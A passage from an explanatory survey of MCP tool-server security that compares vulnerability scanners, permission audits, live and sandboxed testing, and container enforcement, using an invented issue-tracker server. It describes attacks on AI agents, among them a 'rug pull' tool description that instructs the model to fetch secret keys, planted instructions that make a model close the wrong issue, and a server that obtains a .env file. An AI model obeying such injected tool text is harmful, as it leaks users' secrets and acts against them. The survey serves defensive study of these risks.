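| A check in the code prevented command injection | 21 |
| No reason given in the paper | 20 |

A stricter final review confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers, about 21% of the candidate paths. Hou and colleagues caution against reading this percentage as the analyser's precision, because they set MCP-BiFlow to produce many candidates and then confirmed only those that met a strict standard for reporting to developers.

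Another test in the same paper shows how much the confirmed share depends on the standard and the unit of counting. The test, which measured the contribution of each component, covered 859 individual "instances". Reviewers confirmed 424 of them (49%), rejected 133 and left 302 unresolved.

Many of the rejected findings would be correct in a permission audit. The first two reasons in the table account for 175 of the 216 rejections, and both concern who chooses the target of an operation, not whether the tool performs it. So even a perfect privilege analyser would look inaccurate if reviewers judged its findings by whether an attacker could exploit each call.

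The confirmed paths also cover a narrow range of privileges. Of the 118 paths, 111 involve running code, five involve database queries and two involve web requests. None involves file access, which accounts for ten of the 32 known vulnerabilities. The survey therefore provides little evidence of how well the analyser handles files in ordinary servers.

In *Hunt Them All*, the security company Trend Micro used language models both to find vulnerabilities and to check the findings. An agent based on Google's Gemini flagged 17,558 possible vulnerabilities in 19,000 servers. A second agent using the same model removed obvious errors, leaving just over 15,000. The company then gave a random sample of 2,287 findings to an agent based on a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept only 438.

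The same model rejected about one finding in seven, and the other model rejected about four in five. The second agent had a narrower task, and some of Haiku's rejections may have been wrong. Even so, the gap is a reason to be wary of having a model review findings from another copy of itself, since both copies may make the same mistakes.

### Adding safe servers to the test

Sun and colleagues built a test that can measure both false alarms and misses. It contains 130 servers with known vulnerabilities and 130 that two security experts independently examined and found free of such flaws. The safe servers resemble the vulnerable ones in programming language and number of tools. The researchers compared VIPER-MCP with Cisco's scanner and with MCPSafetyScanner, which uses language models to probe a running server.

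| Analyser | Safe servers wrongly flagged | Vulnerable servers missed |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 0 of 130 (0%) | 10 of 130 (7.7%) |
| Cisco's scanner | 32 of 130 (24.6%) | 95 of 130 (73.1%) |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 56 of 130 (43.1%) | 83 of 130 (63.8%) |

VIPER-MCP had an advantage because it had originally discovered 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. If it found all 67 again, its ten misses were among the other 63, and its recall on vulnerabilities that other people had discovered was 53 out of 63, or 84%. According to Sun and colleagues, it missed types of flaw that it does not check for, such as database injection.

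VIPER-MCP's lack of false alarms is more convincing because it reports a vulnerability only after a prompt has made a model call the tool and the attack has had a visible effect, which directly tests whether the tool can be abused. This result still depends on the experts having recognised every flaw in the safe servers.

The other two scanners often flagged tools as flawed just because they were powerful. MCPSafetyScanner treated ordinary file or process access as a sign of compromise. In Sun and colleagues' setup, Cisco's scanner used a language model to judge tools by their descriptions, so it flagged tools that were meant to be powerful and missed flaws visible only in the code.

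Half the servers in this test are vulnerable, which makes the scanners' alerts look more reliable than they would be in practice. If only 50 of 1,000 servers were vulnerable, Cisco's scanner would correctly flag about 13 of them and wrongly flag about 234 of the other 950, at the rates in the table. Only about 5% of the flagged servers would be vulnerable, compared with 52% in the test.

### SCAN-MCP's three levels of assurance

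A count of findings is easier to interpret if it states how far anyone has checked them. Zha and colleagues label the output of SCAN-MCP with three levels:

1. A *candidate* is a possible flow from an untrusted input to a dangerous operation, within one tool or through a chain of several, that passes automatic checks on its structure.
2. A *reported finding* is a candidate for which a language model has also written out an attack and predicted a visible effect, such as a new file or an outgoing request.
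3. A *confirmed finding* is a report whose predicted effect a person has reproduced in an isolated virtual machine.

SCAN-MCP reported 27,123 findings in 10,121 servers. To find out how many could be confirmed, Zha and colleagues drew a random sample of 100 servers, in proportion to the sources and languages in the collection. They ran SCAN-MCP and four other detectors on the sample and applied the same test to every report. One of the four was the language model that SCAN-MCP uses for reasoning, run alone on the raw code.

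| Detector | Reports | Confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 | 82.7% |
| Language model alone | 126 | 64 | 50.8% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 191 | 70 | 36.6% |
| Semgrep | 141 | 27 | 19.1% |
| mcp-scanner (Cisco) | 2 | 0 | 0% |

The 95% confidence interval for the share of SCAN-MCP's reports that were confirmed is 77% to 89%. Some of its 26 unconfirmed reports may be right, because they include attacks that needed an account or storage service the researchers did not have. AI-Infra-Guard mistook some ordinary error messages for information leaks.

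Zha and colleagues' result for Cisco's scanner is not a fair measure of its ability to find vulnerabilities, because they ran it in a mode that checks whether a tool's code matches its description. It produced only two reports in that mode, but flagged 67 of 260 servers when Sun and colleagues ran it to judge descriptions. A scanner's error rates therefore apply only to the mode tested.

SCAN-MCP's filters gave it high precision but also made it miss vulnerabilities. When Zha and colleagues removed the filters, the number of reports on the 100 servers rose from 150 to 519 and precision fell to 32%, but the number of confirmed findings rose from 124 to 168. The filters had removed 44 real findings and 325 that nobody could confirm. Whether the filters are worth using depends on how much time the auditor has to check reports.

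AI-Infra-Guard also found 43 confirmed vulnerabilities that SCAN-MCP missed, and the language model used on its own found 44. SCAN-MCP confirmed 105 vulnerabilities within single tools, so the sample contained at least 105 + 44 = 149, and SCAN-MCP's recall for single-tool vulnerabilities was at most about 70%. The true figure is probably lower, because all the detectors may have missed others. Zha and colleagues do not estimate overall recall, since nobody has a complete list of the vulnerabilities in these servers.

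Nineteen of the confirmed findings were chains of tools. In one, a tool that runs commands blocks dangerous ones such as `rm`, which deletes files, but it will run a script containing `rm` that another tool has written. When Zha and colleagues retried each attack with only the last tool in the chain, none of the 19 worked, which is good evidence that the danger came from the combination.

The 82.7% precision measured in the sample may not hold for all 27,123 reports, so the number of real findings could differ from the roughly 22,400 it implies. The sample produced 1.5 reports per server, compared with 2.7 in the whole collection, and chains made up 13% of its reports instead of 31%. Servers with 50 or more tools account for nearly a third of all reported chains but none of those in the sample, so the precision on these large servers, where chains are most numerous, is unknown.

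### Scanners that flag almost every server

Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, tested existing scanners on a much larger scale. Many published servers do not start as they are, so the team first built a system of cooperating AI agents that works out the environment each server needs, builds it, and diagnoses and repairs failures until the server works. The system confirms that a server works by exchanging real protocol messages with it. The resulting collection, MCPZoo, contains 64,611 distinct servers, of which more than 37,288 run well enough for dynamic analysis.

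The scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky. Chen and colleagues distrust this figure because fewer than half of the alerts they sampled and checked by hand were true, and because different scanners gave inconsistent results.

The hand check covered individual alerts, so it does not show that fewer than half of the flagged servers have a problem. A server with one real flaw and three false alarms is correctly flagged even though most of its alerts are wrong. However, a scanner with many rules can flag nearly every server even if each rule is fairly accurate. If 30 independent rules each wrongly flagged 10% of safe servers, together they would flag 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, of safe servers.

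Two scanners can disagree about a server and both be right if they check for different things. One may flag the server because it can run commands, while the other passes it because it found no command injection. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) argues that when scanners disagree, at most one can be right. That is true, and disagreement is evidence of error, only when the scanners share a definition of "risky".

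Schipper's own scanner, MCP Observatory, puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. Its permission results show the danger of missed permissions rather than false alarms. It raised no permission flag on 27,352 (82%) of the 33,222 servers whose tools it had recorded. Schipper attributes this to its keyword matcher finding no keywords and does not conclude that the servers are safe. Source-code audits support that reading, since Li and colleagues and Bühler and colleagues both found that most servers use the network.

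He also points out that most dashboards use the same green for "found nothing" and "never looked". If MCP Observatory has not read a server's source code, it replaces a good grade with "insufficient evidence". This applied to 1,944 of its 74,101 servers in September 2026.

### The missing test for permission footprints

None of these tests shows how accurate a count of privileged calls is. Collections of vulnerabilities can't show this either, no matter how large they are. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) presents a dataset that records details such as the affected component, the type of flaw, its root cause and the fix. It would not include the invented server, because nobody has reported a flaw in it, or the harmless privileged calls of any real server.

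The closest published test is a small part of *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026). The paper presents MCPAuthChecker, an analyser built to find servers that let one caller use the authorisation another caller obtained. To do this, the analyser has to find each server's tools and the sensitive operations they can reach. The researchers tested these steps on 50 Python servers and 50 JavaScript or TypeScript servers, with 630 tools in total.

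| Step | Language | Recall | Reported false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tools | Python | 94.1% | 7.4% |
| Finding tools | JavaScript/TypeScript | 100% | 8.0% |
| Detecting capabilities | Python | 94% | 9% |
| Detecting capabilities | JavaScript/TypeScript | 96% | 8% |

These figures are encouraging but hard to apply to a footprint. The study groups capabilities into four broad kinds: running things on the system, accessing stored data, using the network, and operating devices or the screen. A tool that reads one file therefore falls into the same group as a tool that deletes a folder. The paper does not state whether it scored capabilities by server, tool or call, and it describes the correct answers only briefly.

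The paper's 7.4% false positive rate for Python tools also conflicts with its own counts. The analyser found 302 of the 321 tools (94.1%) but listed 338. The other 36 must be false positives, so the rate should be 10.7%.

Zha and colleagues labelled their servers in more detail. For all 754 tools in the 100 servers, two researchers independently marked the handler, the code it can reach, and the sources and dangerous operations in that code, then settled their disagreements. SCAN-MCP's labels for sources and dangerous operations were 96% precise, but Zha and colleagues report no recall for this step. They considered it infeasible to list everything an attacker might use in real servers.

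A footprint needs a complete list of privileged calls, which is a more limited task than listing every possible attack. A suitable test set would need the following:

- a written definition of a privileged call and a fixed unit of counting;
- servers drawn at random, with separate results for very large ones and for each language;
- labels for every outside call a tool can reach, including calls that are not privileged;
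- the path from each tool to each call, so that a shared function can have different sensitivity classes;
- labellers who have not seen any analyser's output, because a list based on that output will lack whatever the analyser missed.

The answer key for the invented server would contain five pairs of a tool and a privileged function, if reading the token counts as privileged. It would also list `.json()` as reachable from both issue tools but harmless, and `os.remove` as unreachable. Suppose an analyser reported the two web requests, the process started by `run_tests`, and both uses of `.json()`. Its precision would be 60%, because three of its five reports would be right, and its recall would also be 60%, because it would have found three of the five true pairs.

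The labels would also show at which step an analyser misses calls. A privileged call enters the footprint only if the analyser finds the tool, follows the path and recognises the call, so the recall rates of the three steps multiply. If recall were 94% for finding tools, 61% for following chains of calls and 98% for recognising privileged functions, the combined recall would be about 56%. These rates come from unrelated tests of MCPAuthChecker, PyCG and GPT-4o, so the result is only an illustration.

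Real tool servers may be easier to trace than the programs on which PyCG scored 61%. Zha and colleagues measured how many levels of a project's own functions lie below the handler in 668 tools. The handler called none of the project's other functions in 241 tools, and the chain was one level deep in another 235. About 5% went deeper than three levels. A shorter chain leaves fewer calls for the analysis to miss, but these counts exclude calls inside third-party packages.

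Building the test set would take a lot of work but seems feasible. At Zhang and colleagues' average of 2.79 privileged calls per tool, the 754 tools that Zha and colleagues labelled would contain about 2,100. If the calls were independent and an analyser found 90% of them, the margin of error would be just over one percentage point. In practice it would be wider, because an analyser that fails to recognise one router can miss every call in a server.

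Labellers could check part of their work by running the servers and recording the calls, but this is much easier in some languages than others. When Huang and colleagues tried to start 7,222 local servers for MCP-FSD, 86% of the Python servers and 73% of those on Node.js, the usual platform for JavaScript, started, compared with only 24% of the Go servers and 12% of the Rust servers. A test set limited to servers that start would therefore leave out most servers written in Go and Rust, the languages for which audits have the least evidence.

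## What can source code not reveal about a server's permissions?

Even an analyser that resolved every dynamic call in the invented server and found all its privileged calls would describe only a set of files. Users give authority to a running program, which may contain different code. What that program can do also depends on the token it receives, the machine it runs on and the services it contacts.

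### Is the running server the published one?

A remote server runs on its operator's computer, where users cannot inspect it. An operator hosting the invented server could make `get_issue` copy every issue to another company without changing the public repository.

OX Security's research lead warns in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) that a remote server's code can differ entirely from its repository. The company published a survey of 15,465 publicly listed servers in September 2026. The article reports that their internet addresses came to 5,095 distinct hostnames, but it gives no count of servers whose code differs from their repository.

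About 117 of those hostnames (2.3%) no longer lead to a server. Six are on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. The new owner could run any code there and would receive requests from every AI application still set up to use the old server. Even an accurate audit of the original repository would not help those users. About 23 other hostnames (0.45%) belong to tunnelling services, which give a program on somebody's personal computer a public address.

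Local servers can differ from their repositories too, because users usually install a package from a registry such as npm or PyPI instead of downloading the code from GitHub. *On the Variability of Source Code in Maven Package Rebuilds* (2026) compares the source files distributed with 28 Java packages with the matching versions of their repositories. In 23 of them, at least one distributed file was missing from the repository. Some of the differences are probably harmless. In Apache ZooKeeper, for example, the classes that varied between builds are part of the code that handles version information. These packages are not tool servers, so the rate does not apply to them, but the same mismatch could affect any audit of a server's repository rather than its installed package.

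### Changes after the audit

In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) traced 515 npm servers through 9,273 versions, an average of 18 each. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the tools in the original versions and dropped 22.1%, leaving fewer than half unchanged. Servers also tended to gain tools over time.

Liu and colleagues classify changes to the tools on offer, their parameters and their descriptions. They count a reworded description as a modification even if the tool's privileges stay the same, but they might not count a new call to `os.remove` behind an unchanged interface. The share of tools whose privileges changed could therefore be lower or higher than the share counted as modified.

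A server's privileges can change without a new version of the server. The invented server imports `requests`, and unless the library's version is fixed, an installer will normally download the newest release. If an attacker took over the library and published a release that copied every token it handled, the server would leak its tracker token even though its own code had not changed since the audit.

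Tool definitions can also change while a server is running. Bühler and colleagues describe a "rug pull" attack in which a weather tool behaves normally at first, but after the third call its description changes to include instructions for the model to read a configuration file and retrieve secret keys. An auditor can find the second description if it is in the server's code, but if the server downloads its descriptions, the auditor can see only that it loads text from elsewhere. Shi and colleagues' study of vulnerabilities excluded servers that generate their tool definitions at runtime.

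### Accounts, machines and settings

A server's authority depends on the machine it runs on as well as its account and token. Padilla, who tested live servers over the internet in July 2026, describes a tool called `fetch_url` that accepted any web address. Cloud providers commonly reserve the address 169.254.169.254 for a service that gives each machine information about itself, often including temporary credentials. A request to that address normally fails on a laptop, but on a machine in Amazon's cloud it could give the model access to part of the owner's account.

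Padilla inferred from a delay that the server could reach the service, but did not retrieve any credentials. A request to the service took 11.9 seconds, while one to a comparison address took 0.3 seconds. A request that hung and then failed could produce the same delay, so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The developer has since restricted the tool to approved sites.

A server's code also doesn't always show who may call its tools, since an operator can put a login in front of it. Padilla reports that 91.8% of the 414 fully tested servers lacked OAuth, but some of these used API keys or fixed tokens instead. In the one round of measurements that recorded open access, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone call their tools without credentials. The full tests excluded servers that answered the opening message with an authentication error, which makes the tested group look less protected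 than servers in general.

A server's access also depends on the host's settings. Muncaster (2026), in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*, reports a test by OX Security with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. A malicious server asked for access to a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then asked for `.env`, a file in which developers often keep passwords and keys, and received it without Claude Code asking the user again. Anthropic replied that the setting was working as documented. An auditor who assumed that the user would approve each file would have underestimated this server's access.

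Some scanners examine installed configurations instead of source code. Zha and colleagues excluded two of them, snyk-agent-scan and mcp-shield, from their comparison for this reason, so the comparison does not measure how well such scanners work.

### Effects behind a network call

The issue tracker handles everything that happens after `close_issue` sends its PATCH request. Suppose the tracker's owner has set it to publish a new version of the software once the last open issue is closed. A misled model could trigger a release to thousands of customers by closing that issue, although nothing in the tool server's code refers to releases.

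The service can also allow less than the code suggests. An auditor who read the code of AWS's server without knowing that AWS sometimes lets the server change only its own data would overestimate the server's authority.

Source code also doesn't show where data goes after it reaches a remote service. In OX Security's survey, 15.6% of hostnames led to computers outside the United States, including 19 in China and 18 in Russia. An operator could also start with an American address and redirect the traffic later. A foreign address is not necessarily a problem, and a European company might be more concerned about the American ones. A company that must keep its data in one country cannot confirm from a server's code that the data stays there.

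Source code reveals the least about permissions when a local server only forwards requests to its operator's own service. An audit of that code would find the same web request behind every tool, whether the service looks up the weather or moves money between accounts.

### Disguised behaviour

A malicious author can write a privileged call so that neither the function's name nor the address it contacts appears in the code. Fixed rules can miss such a call, and misleading comments may cause a language model that reads the project to misjudge it. Unusually obscure code with no evident purpose is a reason to look closer, but a server without such code may still be malicious.

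### Servers missing from the studies

Zhang and colleagues could study only servers with public source code, which excluded commercial products and companies' internal servers. Their star requirement also excluded unpopular projects, which made up most of Li and colleagues' larger collection. Zhang and colleagues' GitHub search covered only projects with "MCP Server" in the name, so a popular server with a different name could enter the study only through a curated list.

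By one count, Python and TypeScript account for just over 70% of servers, so up to 30% use other languages. Those servers probably have a different mix of privileges. Given what developers use Go and Java for, an analysis that leaves out both languages may make control over cloud accounts and company data look rarer than it is.

### What live tests add

Testing a server over the internet doesn't depend on its repository being accurate. Padilla collected candidate addresses from 11 sources, including package registries, lists of web certificates and search engines for internet-connected devices. A program sent each address the opening message of an MCP session and kept the addresses that replied correctly. Four rounds of testing in July 2026 confirmed 640 servers. For comparison, the internet-scanning company Censys had counted more than 21,000 public MCP endpoints in May.

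A second program, Corvus, reads each server's tool definitions, calls the tools with specially prepared inputs, and looks for errors, delays and unexpected results. It fully tested 414 of the 640 servers. The others rejected its messages, replied in an unsuitable format or had gone offline. After checking the strongest findings by hand, Padilla reported 68 vulnerabilities to developers.

Padilla says source code analysis alone would not have found three of these. This is convincing for `fetch_url`, where the danger depends on the machine. It is less convincing for a document search that inserted the user's text directly into a database query, because taint analysis can detect this kind of flaw.

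Live tests show little about the full set of permissions a server has. A tester who calls `get_issue` sees the returned issue, but not the token used to make the request or what else that token permits. Padilla counted 687 tools that offer to run commands, but identified them by their names, descriptions and parameters, so the count would exclude a tool that looks harmless but starts a program internally. The tests also stopped once they had shown that a flaw was reachable, to avoid doing damage.

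The results go out of date quickly. Of 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) did not respond as MCP servers three days later. Some may have been temporarily offline, for example because they ran on a developer's laptop. Liu and colleagues observed a slower decline on the hosting platform Smithery, where the share of the 1,869 remote servers that were working fell from 72.7% to 52.0% over 12 weeks.

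Local servers, which usually have all the rights of the user's account, are entirely absent from Padilla's results because they have no public address.

### What sandboxed runs add

An auditor can run a local server in a sandbox instead. Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-SandboxScan*, present a system called SandScope that works roughly as follows:

1. It puts unique fake secrets into environment variables and files.
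2. It starts the server and requests its list of tools.
3. It chooses tools that seem safe to call and invents arguments for them, such as a small number or the path of a planted file.
4. It searches the results that a model would receive for the fake secrets.

If a secret appears in a tool's output, the tool has exposed it, but if none appears, the tool may still have used one. In the invented server, `call_api` reads the tracker token and sends it in a web request, but the token does not appear in the tool's result. SandScope could therefore run `get_issue` without reporting that it uses a credential.

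SandScope also avoids tools whose names or descriptions suggest serious side effects through words such as "delete", "write" and "run". It would probably skip `run_tests`, the most powerful tool in the invented server. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that SandScope can miss behaviour that requires a login, realistic data or several steps.

Many servers do not run well enough to test. SandScope completed a basic scan of only 35 of 100 repositories. It ran 33 of those again with arguments matched to each tool and found exposed data in 12. It could at least recover tool declarations from 71 of the 100 repositories. Of the 1,127 tools in those 71, 886 (79%) were declared to have a security-sensitive ability, but this count is based on claims in descriptions and code, not observed actions.

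### How AgentBound enforces a manifest

Runtime enforcement does not require finding every dangerous path beforehand. AgentBound runs each server in a container, an isolated environment that starts with no access to the user's files, secrets or network. It then grants access to the folders, environment variables and web addresses that the manifest covers and the user has approved. The server's code does not have to change.

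To test this, Bühler and colleagues wrote a server that tried to steal a private key:

| Restriction | Result |
|---|---|
| None | The server read the key and sent it out |
| No network access | The server read the key but could not send it |
| No access to the key file | The server could not read the key |

Blocking the server's network access might not be enough, because the server could return the key as a tool's result, and the attacker could then try to make the model send it out through another server.

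In another test, on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections, AgentBound blocked all nine attacks that tried to use files, commands or addresses outside the approved set. One came from the "Google Maps" server, which builds an attacker's address from character codes. AgentBound blocked the connection when the server tried to make it, so it did not need to interpret that code.

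The attacks that AgentBound did not block needed no additional access. A flaw in a WeChat server let an attacker alter its database queries, and AgentBound could not block the altered queries because the server needed the database for its normal work. AgentBound also did not block the time server's instruction to redirect cryptocurrency transfers.

The test conditions were favourable, because the researchers wrote or checked each manifest by hand and a tester who understood the system approved the permissions. An ordinary user might approve access to a whole home folder to avoid being asked again. A tool such as `fetch_html` is hard to restrict in any case, because it is meant to open whatever page the user needs.

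AgentBound also installs the server's package before it restricts the network, so any code that runs during installation can contact any address. It then converts the permitted hostnames to IP addresses and blocks all other addresses. Unrelated websites sometimes share an IP address, so permitting one may permit another. The protection also depends on Docker, the container software, and the Linux features behind it, and an attacker who found a flaw in either might escape the container.

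The container slows a server only slightly. In tests with five servers, it added about 90 to 430 milliseconds to startup and, after that, less than a millisecond to an average operation.

### Which control covers which gap?

A user of a local server can combine four controls. A source audit shows what the tools can do. A pinned version makes the installer use exactly the packages the auditor examined, including dependencies. A scoped credential is a token with only the rights the task requires. Runtime enforcement restricts the process whatever its code contains.

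The table applies them to four attacks on the invented server, assuming that the token can only read and close issues and that the container allows access only to the project folder, the token and the tracker's address.

| Attack | Source audit | Pinned version | Scoped credential | Runtime enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new release of `requests` sends the token to an attacker | No help if the release came after the audit | Prevents it | Limits what the attacker can do with the token | Blocks the connection |
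| A planted test file reads the user's private keys | Warns that `run_tests` can run any code | No help | No help | Blocks access to the keys |
| A planted test file uses the token to delete the whole project from the tracker | Gives the same warning | No help | The tracker refuses | No help |
| A planted instruction makes the model close the wrong issue | Shows that `close_issue` accepts any issue number | No help | No help | No help |

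Runtime enforcement fails in the third row because the container's limits apply to the whole server. The issue tools need the token and access to the tracker, so any code that `run_tests` starts also has both. Moving `run_tests` to a separate server would solve this.

The last attack uses only authority that the task requires. Someone has to check the issue number before the call runs, or reopen the issue afterwards.

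Pinning also delays security fixes, because somebody must review and install a new version before the server receives them. Old versions may also stop working. So many past versions of real servers failed, often because of broken dependencies, that Liu and colleagues had to create artificial updates for their benchmark.

The user of a remote server cannot pin its code or run it in a container, and the operator may be running different code from what was audited in the repository. Of the four controls, only the scoped credential still works reliably, because the service that issued the token enforces its limits regardless of what code the operator runs.
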